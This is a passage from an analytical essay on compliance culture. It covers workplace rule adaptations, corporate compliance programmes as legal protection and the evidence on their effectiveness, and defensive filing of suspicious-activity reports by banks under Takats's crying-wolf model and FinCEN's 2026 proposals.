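Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, studied how both models work in practice in a Dutch air force squadron. They interviewed 12 of its 55 members and collected 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted, nearly always because complying with a rule got in the way of safety, productivity or training. In 22 of them, members had worked out an unofficial routine. One was a single page listing the information needed to request training grounds, a process that took at least two weeks.

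Twelve of the 22 routines broke a rule or guideline, and people outside the squadron could not see seven of those twelve. The routines improved productivity in 19 cases. They improved safety in four and made it slightly worse in four others, and the squadron had tested only one routine for new risks. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that organisations do better when they combine the models. Their figures also give defenders of rules reason to worry about such adaptations, which mostly got work done faster, because hardly anyone checked their other effects. But the sample is small, the researchers chose the squadron because they expected it to be good at improvising, and they judged the effects from its members' own accounts.

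### Where the two views part

Few people on either side would abolish rules or forbid judgment. They disagree about four narrower matters, including whether documented compliance changes outcomes. Defenders of rules expect records to match practice closely enough that requiring records improves practice, while critics expect records to stop matching practice once an outsider is counting them. Michigan's teams tracked infections and Ontario's ministry tracked completed checklists, and only Michigan saw a large improvement. This fits the multitask model's prediction that people put effort into what is measured, but the two programmes differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. A better test would compare hospitals' records with what observers see in the operating theatre, then check which of the two predicts deaths.

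They also disagree about heavier penalties. If breaking rules causes accidents, stiffer penalties should prevent some. Dekker expects them to backfire in unusual situations, because people who fear punishment wait for more evidence before departing from a procedure, and in an emergency they may not have time. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre that is critical of heavy regulation, reports in a summary that Australian mine workers became less concerned with judging actual safety and more with avoiding sanctions. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that staff in English intensive care resented infection policies they saw as harsh, which put some of them off the new programme. But infections were falling across England while those policies were in force, so the resentment does not show that the pressure failed.

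Looser rules may let firms use judgment they already have, but may not create it where it is missing. Critics often hope that looser rules will restore judgment, since a firm given only a goal has to think about its own hazards. Hale and colleagues partly support this, arguing that detailed outside rules turn managers' attention towards the regulator, and that small firms facing such rules tend to wait for an inspector and then follow his instructions. But they also report that small firms struggle with flexible rules, and often ignore them or carry out only the parts that seem like common sense. Large firms with complex technology and their own experts cope much better.

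The underlying question in these disputes is who can be trusted to judge. The bottom-up model relies on experienced workers, but an outsider cannot easily tell an expert's adaptation from a mistake or a convenient shortcut, and a novice who copies it may not know why it worked. The top-down model relies on the people who write the rules, who have interests of their own. Hale and colleagues point out that the public is more likely to blame regulators for failing to prevent a new problem than for controlling an old one too heavily, so regulators add rules to be safe. The bank's compliance officer does something similar when she files a report she does not believe in.

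## Compliance programmes as legal protection, and whether they reduce misconduct

The bank's compliance officer files her needless report because she fears punishment. Company directors also value paperwork because, in the United States, it can reduce a company's punishment after an employee commits a crime. *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* (Stucke, 2014) explains that American courts can convict a company for what employees did within their authority and partly for its benefit, even if they disobeyed express instructions. No large company can watch everyone, so its lawyers want something to show a prosecutor. This is usually a compliance programme, which consists of a code of conduct, training, monitoring, a channel for reporting violations and a senior manager in charge. People who hold the third view of checklist culture think such programmes exist mainly for this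 legal use and only secondarily to prevent crime.

### What a programme is worth to an offender

Modern compliance programmes grew out of a scandal over fraud and kickbacks among American defence contractors in the 1980s. Fifty-five contractors agreed to adopt codes of conduct and appoint ethics officers. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, calls the agreement a largely successful effort to fend off federal regulators. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges, issued guidelines for organisations that closely resembled the contractors' agreement. Early drafts gave no credit for compliance programmes, and business groups lobbied hard for it. The Commission describes its philosophy as "carrot and stick", on the theory that companies will police themselves if they have a reason to. Some in the compliance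 trade expected the guidelines to create plenty of work for ethics consultants.

Under the guidelines, a judge first sets a base fine, which is the largest of the company's gain, the loss it deliberately or recklessly caused and a figure from a table of offences. The judge then multiplies the base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on the company's culpability score. A base fine of $10 million can therefore become a fine of between $500,000 and $40 million. An "effective" compliance programme takes three points off the score, which can cut the fine by up to 60%. Reporting the offence, cooperating and accepting responsibility lower the score further, and the involvement of senior managers raises it. A programme can count as effective even if it failed to prevent the crime in question, as long as the company designed and enforced it well enough that it should generally work.

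Hardly any convicted company has received this credit, and Krawiec found only two organisations that did between 1994 and 2001. Most companies that courts sentence are small, and either have no programme or lose the credit because senior managers took part in the crime. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) reports that small private businesses account for more than 95% of corporate convictions each year. Large companies usually negotiate a settlement instead, and their programmes help them bargain.

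For a large company, then, the greater benefit is a prosecutor's decision not to charge it. In foreign bribery cases, the Department of Justice may decline to prosecute a company because of its compliance programme, even if the programme did not stop the bribery. When Stucke wrote, the department's antitrust lawyers gave no credit for a programme, reasoning that its benefit is to prevent the crime. When the tyre maker Bridgestone admitted both bribery and price-fixing, the department required it to improve only its anti-bribery programme.

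The protection may be weaker than companies think. Bowman (2004), in *Drifting Down the Dnieper with Prince Potemkin*, found little evidence that having a programme affects whether federal prosecutors bring charges. But companies act on their lawyers' advice, and in a 2000 survey of ethics officers, 53% said the guidelines had strongly influenced their organisation's commitment to ethics. This only partly supports the third view, because a company can adopt a programme for legal reasons and still prevent some crime with it.

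### How protection could displace prevention

Prosecutors and judges usually examine a programme after it has failed at least once, and they have few ways of telling how well it works the rest of the time. They can easily check whether the company has a code, a hotline and training records. Krawiec argues that a firm that profits from misconduct can therefore copy the outward signs of an effective programme and reduce its liability without changing how anyone behaves. Any large organisation will have some violations, so even an honest, well-run firm must match its industry's usual programme or risk a harsher penalty. If she is right, the legal incentive that produces cosmetic compliance in dishonest firms also produces defensive compliance in honest ones.

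Krawiec traces the problem to vague law. Legislators and senior judges leave words such as "effective" undefined, and companies define them with help from lawyers and consultants who earn their living from compliance programmes. Her main example is workplace harassment. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some cases if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the employee had unreasonably failed to use their procedures. The Court never said that a written policy alone would be enough, but many lower courts have treated it as enough. One ruled for an employer that had a policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used and a two-hour training session. In another case, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but because she had not used the channels in the employer's policy, the court held that the employer did not know about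 the harassment.

Legal caution can also change what a programme teaches. After courts admitted managers' remarks in diversity sessions as evidence of discrimination, lawyers began to recommend "jury worthy" training in which nobody discusses prejudice or stereotypes. Managers who cannot talk about prejudice in training seem less likely to notice it in their own decisions. This would be crowding out in the strict sense, because employers would be removing the part of the session that exercised judgment to keep the record legally safe. Krawiec does not measure this effect, though, and there was little evidence that the earlier sessions changed behaviour either.

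Laufer compares a compliance programme to insurance. A homeowner with fire insurance may take less care with candles, which economists call moral hazard. In Laufer's account, a company buys just enough compliance to make a crime look like the act of a "wayward" employee. Its lawyers may even help prosecutors to build the case against that employee. Once the company has shifted the blame, it has less reason to prevent the next crime, especially if senior managers "wink" at lawbreaking that raises profits. Laufer sorts firms by how much they spend on compliance and by whether their managers tolerate crime:

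| | Managers tolerate lawbreaking | Managers do not tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Low spending on compliance | Most misconduct | Limited misconduct |
| High spending on compliance | Moderate misconduct | Limited misconduct |

The table comes from theory, and it is hard to reconcile with Laufer's claim that buying compliance can increase misconduct. In the table, among firms whose managers tolerate lawbreaking, those that spend more on compliance break the law less. In one survey Laufer cites, of large and medium-sized American firms, 27% of respondents said their organisation knowingly broke the law at least sometimes, and 45% of employees felt pressure to cut corners. These figures suggest that many managers tolerate lawbreaking, but they cannot show that buying compliance as insurance made them more willing to.

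The best data on legal protection come from discrimination cases. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Their theory, which they call legal endogeneity, is that the companies that must obey a law help decide what obeying it means. They argue that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies first become symbols of lawful conduct inside companies, and that lawyers and judges then start to infer from their mere presence that an employer did not discriminate. Judges deferred to these structures more over time, and did so most when the plaintiff had little power or when the case depended on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly.

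In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) studied a representative sample of opinions from the same period and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures without examining them. The correlation may overstate the effect of this deference, because a judge who already favours the employer may mention its policies as an extra reason. Published opinions also leave out disputes that employers settle. Even with these limits, judges who treat a policy as proof of fair treatment are relying on a form of false assurance.

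A company that designs its programme for prosecutors may also look for the wrong dangers. Martinez (2026), in *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, argues that companies have built programmes where enforcement has been heavy, such as bribery, money laundering and privacy, although the authorities' priorities often differ from a particular business's main risks. If so, whole departments are being diverted from those risks. She points to companies that keep offending despite large programmes, such as HSBC, which agreed to pay more than $100 million over fraud a year after its money-laundering settlement expired. The sequence fits her argument, but so large a bank might have had a fraud case under any kind of programme. Haugh (2017), in *The Criminalization of Compliance*, thinks the flaw goes deeper, and that programmes that imitate criminal law in how they write rules, investigate and punish can never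 be fully effective.

### What studies of misconduct have found

If programmes are mainly cosmetic, companies that have them should break the law about as often as companies that don't. When Krawiec reviewed the research in 2003, she found only three large studies that tested this systematically. None showed that the programmes described in the sentencing guidelines deterred lawbreaking.

M. Cash Mathews (1987) examined 485 corporations and the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980. She found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. Companies whose codes mentioned protecting the firm's reputation or required employees to sign statements of compliance had more violations than others. Mathews suggested that law-abiding companies may feel less need to convince others that they are reputable. The data end more than ten years before the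 guidelines appeared, so they are weak evidence about the fuller programmes that followed.

In *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality*, McKendall and Wagner (1997) studied serious violations of federal environmental law at 80 American industrial firms. Firms in less profitable industries had more violations. A firm's ethical climate was also related to violations, but in combination with other conditions, such as its size, structure and profits. The study is only indirect evidence about compliance programmes, because a firm can have a good ethical climate with few formal procedures, or a poor one with many.

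Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers (2002) carried out the closest test of the guidelines, comparing companies' compliance programmes with their violations of federal workplace safety rules over time. They measured every recommended element except appointing a person in charge. According to Krawiec, they found that these programmes had no effect on lawbreaking. Their one robust result was that companies with more of the recommended elements had more wilful and repeat violations, the kinds that managers are most likely to know about. They speculated that some companies use programmes to hide managers' involvement or to reduce the penalty for deliberate violations.

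That result has a less sinister explanation. A company can commit a repeat violation only if inspectors have caught it before, and being caught gives it good reason to adopt a programme. Past violations would then explain both the programme and the repeat offences. The finding that programmes had no overall effect is harder to explain away, though it concerns one area of law and programmes from more than twenty years ago.

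Interviews suggest that codes of conduct also have little effect on employees' behaviour. Mark Schwartz (2001) interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies for about an hour each. They overwhelmingly said that the code had not changed their behaviour, and some had never consulted it. People may be poor judges of what influences them, but these employees could not recall specific instances in which the code had changed what they did.

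Later research is somewhat more favourable to compliance programmes. In *Compliance Management Systems*, Coglianese and Nash (2021) reviewed studies, including Parker and Nielsen's *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), of the checklist-like systems that firms use to identify their legal duties, assign responsibility for them and track progress. They concluded that firms with certain types of system have fewer violations and manage risk better, but that the effects are rather modest. They think large organisations also need suitable managerial attitudes, cultures and information technology. The improvement in risk management is the opposite of what crowding out would predict, but it was found only for certain types of system, so it does not rule out crowding out in others.

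*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviews 265 studies of government measures such as laws, inspections and penalties, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about compliance programmes. The review sorted the measures into 40 categories and had enough data to calculate an average effect for 19. Most of the averages pointed towards less crime but were not statistically significant, and some pointed the other way. Only regulatory policy, such as inspections, had a consistent effect, and only on individuals.

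The review is still relevant to the argument because, if official penalties deter companies only weakly, a discount on those penalties may give them little reason to invest in prevention. Simpson and colleagues also found that less rigorous studies were more likely to report an effect. Most of the studies in favour of internal programmes are not experiments, so they may have the same bias.

Haga, Huhtamäki and colleagues, in *Nothing to fear*, used machine learning to measure corporate culture and compared the results with records of safety and employment violations. Firms with stronger cultures had fewer violations and paid lower fines. This fits Coglianese and Nash's view that managers' attitudes matter, but Haga and colleagues did not test whether a compliance programme can create such a culture.

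### Why recorded violations can mislead

All of these comparisons depend on detected violations. An undiscovered price-fixing agreement appears in no database, and customers who overpay because of it may never know. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?*, by Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie, adds that companies are unlikely to report their most serious offences to regulators because they fear liability. Governments regularly survey individuals about crimes they have suffered, but *Building Better Compliance* points out that nobody collects comparable data on corporate compliance.

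A good programme can increase the amount of misconduct a company detects even as it reduces the amount that occurs. Suppose a company's sales staff pay 100 bribes a year and the company discovers 10 of them. It introduces serious training, a hotline that staff trust and checks on unusual payments. Staff now pay 60 bribes a year, but the company discovers 30. A rival with the same level of bribery buys a standard training video and sets up a hotline, but employees who call it tend to lose their jobs, so fewer people report what they see.

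| | Bribes paid | Share discovered | Bribes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either company before its programme | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| First company, with a working programme | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Rival, with a cosmetic programme | 100 | 5% | 5 |

The first company has prevented 40 bribes, but its recorded violations have tripled, while the rival has prevented none and its recorded violations have halved. A researcher who counted recorded bribes would wrongly rank the rival's programme higher. The first company's count would fall only if it discovered fewer than about 17% of the 60 remaining bribes, since discovering 10 of them would give the same count as before.

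This bias is greatest for offences that companies find and report themselves. It should be smaller for offences found in unannounced government inspections, although a trusted complaints system might also make employees more willing to call an inspector. The workplace safety study by McKendall and her co-authors is probably less affected than a study of self-reported bribery would be.

Companies also choose when to adopt a compliance programme, unless a court orders them to. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018) reports that between 2002 and 2016, American courts ordered 530 organisations to create programmes as part of their sentences. A study comparing these organisations with companies that had never needed a programme would find more past crime among those with programmes, whatever effect the programmes had. Bias can also make a programme look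 better than it is, because careful managers may adopt one and also run a law-abiding company for unrelated reasons.

Violations are hard to count, so a study that finds no effect could have missed a real benefit. This weakens the case against compliance programmes, but their defenders still need evidence that the programmes reduce misconduct.

### Committed managers and better measures

Defenders say that critics judge all programmes by the bad ones. Lytton and Swenson argue that governments should encourage companies to develop strong programmes of their own, as well as punish companies for misconduct. Swenson led the task force that drafted the sentencing guidelines, and Lytton was a lawyer at one of the defence contractors whose experience the task force drew on. Critics may see the use of that experience as the industry influence that Krawiec complains of, but Lytton and Swenson see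 it as a way for the drafters to learn what had worked.

*State of Ethics in Large Companies*, a survey report from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an industry body, finds that pressure to break standards and retaliation against people who report misconduct become extremely rare in the largest companies with effective programmes. Employees are well placed to notice both, and some of what they see would never reach a regulator. But the finding concerns programmes that the surveyors already class as effective, so it does not show whether adopting an ordinary one would help.

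Both sides accept that senior managers matter a great deal. Krawiec cites a 1999 study by Gary Weaver and colleagues, who found that managers' support for an ethics programme did more to deter misconduct than outside pressure such as the guidelines, which tended to produce formal changes that stayed separate from everyday work. Krawiec also accepts that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations and may use their programmes to do so. The two sides disagree about whether the programme itself adds anything. Committed managers might get the same results without it, or they might need its hotline and audits to learn what is happening several levels below them. A study could test this by comparing companies with equally committed managers but different programmes, though commitment is hard to measure from outside.

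Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, thinks companies and prosecutors could learn much more from data that compliance programmes already produce. He cites a survey of compliance officers in which only 70% of firms tried to measure whether their programmes worked, and only half of those were reasonably confident they were doing it properly. Most firms judge their training by the share of employees who complete it, which Soltes compares to judging a teacher by how many students hand in their final exams.

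Prosecutors have tried to ask better questions about compliance programmes. In February 2017 the Justice Department's Fraud Section published a long list of questions for companies, including how they had measured the effectiveness of their training. It warned that the list was neither a checklist nor a formula, and did not say what a good answer would be. Many law firms and companies treated the list as a handbook anyway, and many companies believed that adequate answers would show that their programme was effective. Stucke had already argued in 2014 that companies seeking a legal reward would demand exact instructions for earning it and copy one another's programmes. He also feared that treating compliance as a financial bargain would weaken the ethical norms that already deter people from crime.

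Soltes proposes deciding what each part of a programme should achieve and then testing whether it does, using data from hotlines, training and disciplinary cases. For example, a company that wants staff to recognise a bribe could train half its offices first and compare how employees in both groups respond to a realistic request from a supposed customer. It could test its hotline by placing calls about invented violations and recording how many reach an investigator. The first test measures prevention and the second measures detection, whereas a count of recorded bribes reflects both. Managers could still learn to perform well on the tests, as the multitask model would predict, but it is harder to use paperwork to pass a staged request than to raise a completion rate.

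Companies have a legal reason to avoid such tests. If a company finds that its training doesn't work, a prosecutor or plaintiff might use the record of that finding against it. Van Rooij and Rorie want regulators to reassure companies that measuring outcomes properly will not hurt them. Without that reassurance, a company that wants its programme mainly for legal protection may find it safer to count completed courses.

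## Defensive reporting of suspicious bank transactions

Unlike records of completed training, which stay inside a company, suspicious activity reports go to the government, where investigators search them for criminals to pursue. A bank that files reports only to protect itself can therefore make it harder for investigators to judge which transactions are dangerous.

### What banks must report, and what a mistake costs them

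American banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main law against money laundering. Some of these reports need no judgment. A bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000, so launderers break large sums into smaller deposits. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that the government introduced the suspicious activity report in 1996 to make up for this weakness. If a customer deposits $9,500 in cash on four consecutive days, no single deposit reaches the limit, but the bank can report the pattern. The government deliberately left the word "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn a simple rule and work around it, and so that banks would have to keep improving their understanding of how laundering is done.

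The reporting rule therefore originally required banks to judge risk. A bank must file a report when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction involves money from crime, is designed to evade the Act or has no apparent lawful purpose. The words "reason to suspect" put even a bank that noticed nothing at legal risk, because a regulator who already knows that the customer was a trafficker may decide that the bank should have noticed.

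Failing to file reports can be very expensive. Takáts lists penalties of $25 million for Riggs Bank, $24 million for Arab Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank. In June 2026 the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $7.5 million for failing to file hundreds of reports over more than four years, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026).

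A needless report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, and Takáts notes that nobody fines a bank for a false alarm. Most of the harm falls on the customer, who now has a file in a government database. Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, was once falsely reported for money laundering, and his case reached the newspapers. Most customers never find out, because the law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a report, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Customers can't complain about a report they don't know exists, so banks rarely hear from the only people with a reason to object.

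### A regulator's warning

FinCEN's director identified the problem as early as 2004. In *Remarks of William J. Fox*, a speech to bankers and lawyers, Fox (2004) called it "defensive filing". He said that banks were filing more and more reports on transactions that did not meet the legal test, often on the advice of their lawyers or risk managers. He thought the banks' fear of looking soft on money laundering, and especially on terrorist financing, was justified.

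Fox linked the increase to recent penalties. AmSouth had just agreed to forfeit $40 million in a deal with federal prosecutors in Mississippi, who deferred a criminal case over missing and inaccurate reports. Without commenting on that case, Fox said he was seriously worried about a trend towards prosecuting banks for failures that Congress had meant regulators to handle as civil matters. He also complained that bankers rarely read the orders that explained a penalty. They heard only the bank's name, the size of the fine and a vague phrase about breaking the laundering laws. That is enough to frighten a compliance officer, but it does not explain what the bank did wrong.

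He blamed bank examiners too. Congress had been pressing their agencies, and "zero tolerance" had become fashionable in examinations. Fox said he had heard too many stories of examiners judging a bank by how many reports similar-sized banks had filed. He gave no count of these stories, but they embarrassed his fellow regulators, and he had little reason to invent them. Under this practice, a bank that filed extra reports to keep up with its rivals would raise the number examiners used to judge those rivals the next year.

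Fox considered the objection that more information surely helps investigators, and replied that it may or may not. Storage was cheap, and he expected software to help separate useful reports from useless ones. But he still thought that needless reports diluted the value of the rest, and that information about innocent transactions should not be kept in a government computer.

The authorities had responded by 2005. The Justice Department had centralised decisions about prosecuting banks under the Act, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had deliberately leaked a memo saying it had no zero-tolerance policy. Takáts reads both as signs that the pressure was easing.

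### How higher fines can produce less information

Takáts, an economist then at Princeton, built a model to show how this pressure could backfire. It has one bank, one authority and one transaction. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. If it does, it receives a private signal, which is high if the transaction looks like laundering and low if it doesn't. The signal is more accurate than chance but sometimes wrong.

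Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 transactions, 100 are laundering and 9,900 are honest. The signal is high for 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 of the honest ones. A transaction with a high signal therefore has a 90 in 1,080 chance of being laundering, or about 8%. One with a low signal has a 10 in 8,920 chance, or about 0.1%.

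The bank next decides whether to report. In the model, it cannot pass on the signal, because a short form cannot hold everything a branch knows about a customer and nobody can reconstruct that knowledge later. The authority sees only whether a report has arrived and uses this to decide how hard to investigate. Its capacity is limited in that each further step towards certainty takes more resources than the last. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest transaction.

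A bank with a given signal reports when

chance of laundering × chance that the authority uncovers an unreported crime × fine > cost of filing.

Suppose a report costs $50 to file and the authority uncovers one in a hundred unreported crimes. With a fine of $1 million, not reporting a low-signal transaction costs the bank an expected $11, so it doesn't file. With a fine of $25 million, the expected cost rises to $280, so the bank files even though it still thinks the customer is almost certainly honest. The bank starts filing when the fine reaches about $4.5 million, with no change in the transaction or the officer's opinion of it.

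Fines can also be too low. Monitoring costs money, so a bank that expects no serious penalty won't monitor. If monitoring costs $5 a transaction, the fine has to reach about $116,000 before it is worthwhile for the bank to monitor and report only the high signals.

| Fine | What the bank does | What the authority learns from a report | Laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or very small | Neither monitors nor reports | There are no reports | Little |
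| $116,000 to $4.5 million | Monitors, and reports high signals only | The chance of laundering is 8%, not 1% | Most |
| Above $4.5 million | Monitors, and reports everything | Nothing | As little as with no fine |

When the bank reports every transaction, the authority learns no more than if it had received no reports. Society is worse off than if there were no fines, because the bank now spends money on monitoring and filing that helps nobody. Takáts calls this excessive reporting "crying wolf".

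In this model, the bank's officers still know which transactions look bad, but their knowledge no longer reaches the people who could act on it. Real banks might lose that knowledge too, because an officer who will file a report regardless of what she finds has less reason to look carefully. Takáts excludes this possibility by assuming that a bank must monitor a transaction before it can report it.

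The bank jumps suddenly to reporting everything because there are only two signals. If suspicion came in many degrees, a rising fine would gradually lower the bank's cut-off for reporting, and each new batch of reports would be based on weaker suspicion than the last.

Takáts recommends, counterintuitively, that fines be lowered, and that they fall further as laundering becomes more harmful. The authority investigates more harmful crimes harder, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank and must be reduced to keep the bank's incentives unchanged. On this reasoning, the tougher penalties of the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001 were an understandable mistake. Takáts also suggests a fine-free period for banks with good reporting records.

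His other proposal is to charge banks a fee for each report, because a needless report makes every other report a little less useful and the bank that files it bears none of that loss. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. The idea draws on the multitask model of Holmstrom and Milgrom. The authority wants the bank both to look for crime and to be selective about what it reports, but a penalty for missed reports encourages only the looking. By the same logic, technology that makes filing cheaper makes the problem worse. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the fine at which the bank starts to report everything would fall from about $4.5 million to $450,000.

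One alternative is to let banks grade their suspicions, so that the officer could file her report on the house purchase and mark it as weak. This would restore much of the lost information if banks graded honestly. But a bank might fear that prosecutors would treat a "weak" mark on a real launderer as proof of carelessness. It would then mark every report as strong, and the grades would no longer distinguish strong suspicions from weak ones.

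### What the extra reports do to an investigation

How much investigators lose depends on what they do with the reports. Suppose that 100 of another 10,000 transactions are criminal, and that the authority can investigate 200 reports. A selective bank files 400 reports, including 60 of the criminal transactions. If investigators pick 200 reports at random, they find 30 criminal transactions on average. A bank that reports defensively files 4,000 reports, including 90 of the criminal transactions, and a random 200 of those contain only 4.5 on average. Investigators therefore find 85% fewer criminal transactions, even though the bank has reported 50% more of them.

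Competent investigators don't pick reports at random, though. Software can rank reports by the names, amounts and descriptions in them. Suppose a program flags 80% of the criminal reports and 10% of the innocent ones. Investigators take the flagged reports first, then pick at random from the rest if they have capacity left. The last row of the table gives the results with a better program, which flags only 2% of the innocent reports.

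| How investigators choose 200 reports | Criminals found among 400 reports | Criminals found among 4,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30 | 4.5 |
| Program that wrongly flags 10% of innocent reports | 52 | 31 |
| Program that wrongly flags 2% of innocent reports | 53 | 72 |

The weaker program reduces the loss from 85% to about 40%, and the better one eliminates it. The defensive bank's larger set of reports then becomes more useful than the selective bank's, because it covers 30 criminals whom the selective bank never reported.

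Defensive filing helps a detective who already suspects someone and searches the database by name, because the number of other reports doesn't matter to her. She finds a report on 90 of the 100 criminals if the frightened bank did the filing, compared with 60 for the selective bank.

Dilution is therefore harmful mainly when investigators use reports to find crimes they don't already know about, and when the reports contain too little detail to be ranked. The authority in Takáts's model faces the worst case, because it can see that a report exists but not what it contains. Takáts proves that more reports can mean less information, but his model probably overstates how often this happens. The weakest reports may also be the hardest to rank, because a bank officer who sees nothing wrong with a transaction has little to write about it.

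Even if investigators had perfect software, the bank would still spend staff time on the extra reports. At half an hour to three hours each, the 3,600 extra reports would take between 1,800 and 10,800 hours. That is roughly one to six people working for a year on transactions that the bank mostly believes are honest. If those people would otherwise have been looking for launderers, the extra reports divert them from that work as well as diluting the pool of reports.

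### What the figures can and cannot prove

Takáts tested his model against American data from the late 1990s and early 2000s. If fines had become excessive, reports should have risen while prosecutions fell. Penalties and restitution of all kinds grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's own fines rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers rose by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount of money laundered stayed roughly constant.

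FinCEN's public statements at the time fit this account. In 2005 it said banks were becoming convinced that they could avoid scrutiny by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious, and that law enforcement would suffer if this continued.

The pattern matches the model's prediction, but the data cover one country over less than a decade, when other things were also changing. After September 2001 federal agents had new priorities, which could have reduced laundering cases regardless of the quality of the reports. The decline in prosecutions also began before FinCEN imposed any of its large fines. And Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so his figures leave out reports that helped convict people of more serious crimes, such as drug trafficking. He himself describes the evidence as scattered and offers his policies as suggestions for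 debate.

A rise in reports is ambiguous for much the same reason as a rise in recorded bribes. Banks may be filing out of fear, or they may have become better at spotting launderers. Fox said FinCEN had figures and anecdotes to prove that defensive filing was happening, but he did not present the figures in his speech. A stronger test would be to take random samples of reports from before and after a large fine and have experienced investigators judge, without knowing the dates, which met the legal standard. If a smaller share met it after the fine, fear would be the likelier explanation.

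Some official uses of the database benefit from a large volume of reports. Morrison Foerster reports that in September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of investment scams run from overseas centres. The analysis found about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity in 33,904 reports that financial institutions filed between September 2023 and December 2025. A second analysis found about $17.5 billion with a possible link to health care fraud. Analysts who study patterns across tens of thousands of reports can learn from filings that would never justify an investigation on their own. The dollar totals measure only what financial institutions found suspicious, so they do not show how many scammers went to prison.

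### Banks that report too little

The record includes large penalties against financial firms as well as defensive filing. In October 2026 the Treasury fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, the department's third-largest penalty ever, according to *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (Wiseman and Amiri, 2026). The two larger ones were settlements of roughly $4 billion with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2023 and about $3 billion with Canada's TD Bank in 2024.

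Bank of America admitted that it had wilfully broken the law. It had failed to report more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions on time, including over $1 billion that involved national security or other priority risks, such as Chinese money-laundering networks (*Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion*, 2026). In December 2024, before the fine, the OCC (2024) had ordered the bank to fix its programme, citing late reports and an earlier fault in its customer checks that it had not corrected.

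This counts as rule-breaking rather than crowding out, because stricter adherence to the reporting duty would have put those transactions in front of investigators sooner. Nothing in the Treasury's announcement suggests that the bank's staff missed them because they were busy with needless reports, though that remains possible.

Cases like this are a problem for Takáts's argument that fines should come down. He treats banks as honest informants whose only costs are monitoring and paperwork, and he assumes they earn nothing from transactions. Real banks earn money from their customers, including criminals. Reporting a lucrative client may mean losing that client, which costs the bank far more than filing the report. Such a bank might over-report small customers, whom it can easily afford to lose, and under-report large ones. Its total number of reports would still look normal to an examiner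 who compared it with its rivals.

Repeat offenders raise another doubt. InvestmentNews notes that the June 2026 settlement was the third such action against Bank of America's Merrill Lynch since 2017. FinCEN's $125 million penalty against UBS's brokerage arm in August 2026 was its second against that firm. The earlier fines may have been too small to change these firms' behaviour. Or large organisations may not respond to expected fines as smoothly as the model's bank does, because the managers who set monitoring budgets may have changed jobs before a penalty arrives.

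Regulators can punish wilful neglect heavily and still be lenient about honest misjudgment. The bank officer with the house purchase would have little to fear if her employer were sure that regulators would treat one wrong call more leniently than years of ignored warnings. American regulators are now trying to write that distinction into law.

### The reform proposed in 2026

In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for the anti-money-laundering programmes that banks and other financial firms must run. The year before, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had complained that supervision had a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Fox had used almost the same words two decades earlier, so any relief the leaked memo of 2005 brought had not lasted.

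The proposal separates establishing a programme from maintaining it. To establish one, a bank must design policies and controls that suit its risks, arrange independent tests, train its staff and put someone in the United States in charge. It then maintains the programme by carrying it out "in all material respects". A bank that fails to establish a programme stays fully exposed to penalties. If a bank has established one properly, regulators could take serious action under these rules only over a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out, not over isolated or technical lapses. The other federal bank regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice, and consider its views, before taking significant supervisory action under authority it has delegated to them.

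Under FinCEN's approach, a material failure would still include a monitoring system that misses large volumes of transactions, or staff who consistently ignore red flags. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. Banks would have to give more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. They would have considerable freedom to decide which are which, on the grounds that they know their customers better than the government does.

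In the crying-wolf model, this would reduce the expected penalty for an honest mistake while keeping it high for a bank that doesn't look for suspicious transactions. That is close to what Takáts wanted, although he would also have raised the cost of a needless report. But the protection covers enforcement actions based on the programme rules, and the duty to report a suspicious transaction is separate. Bank of America admitted to breaking both. A cautious lawyer might therefore still advise the officer to file.

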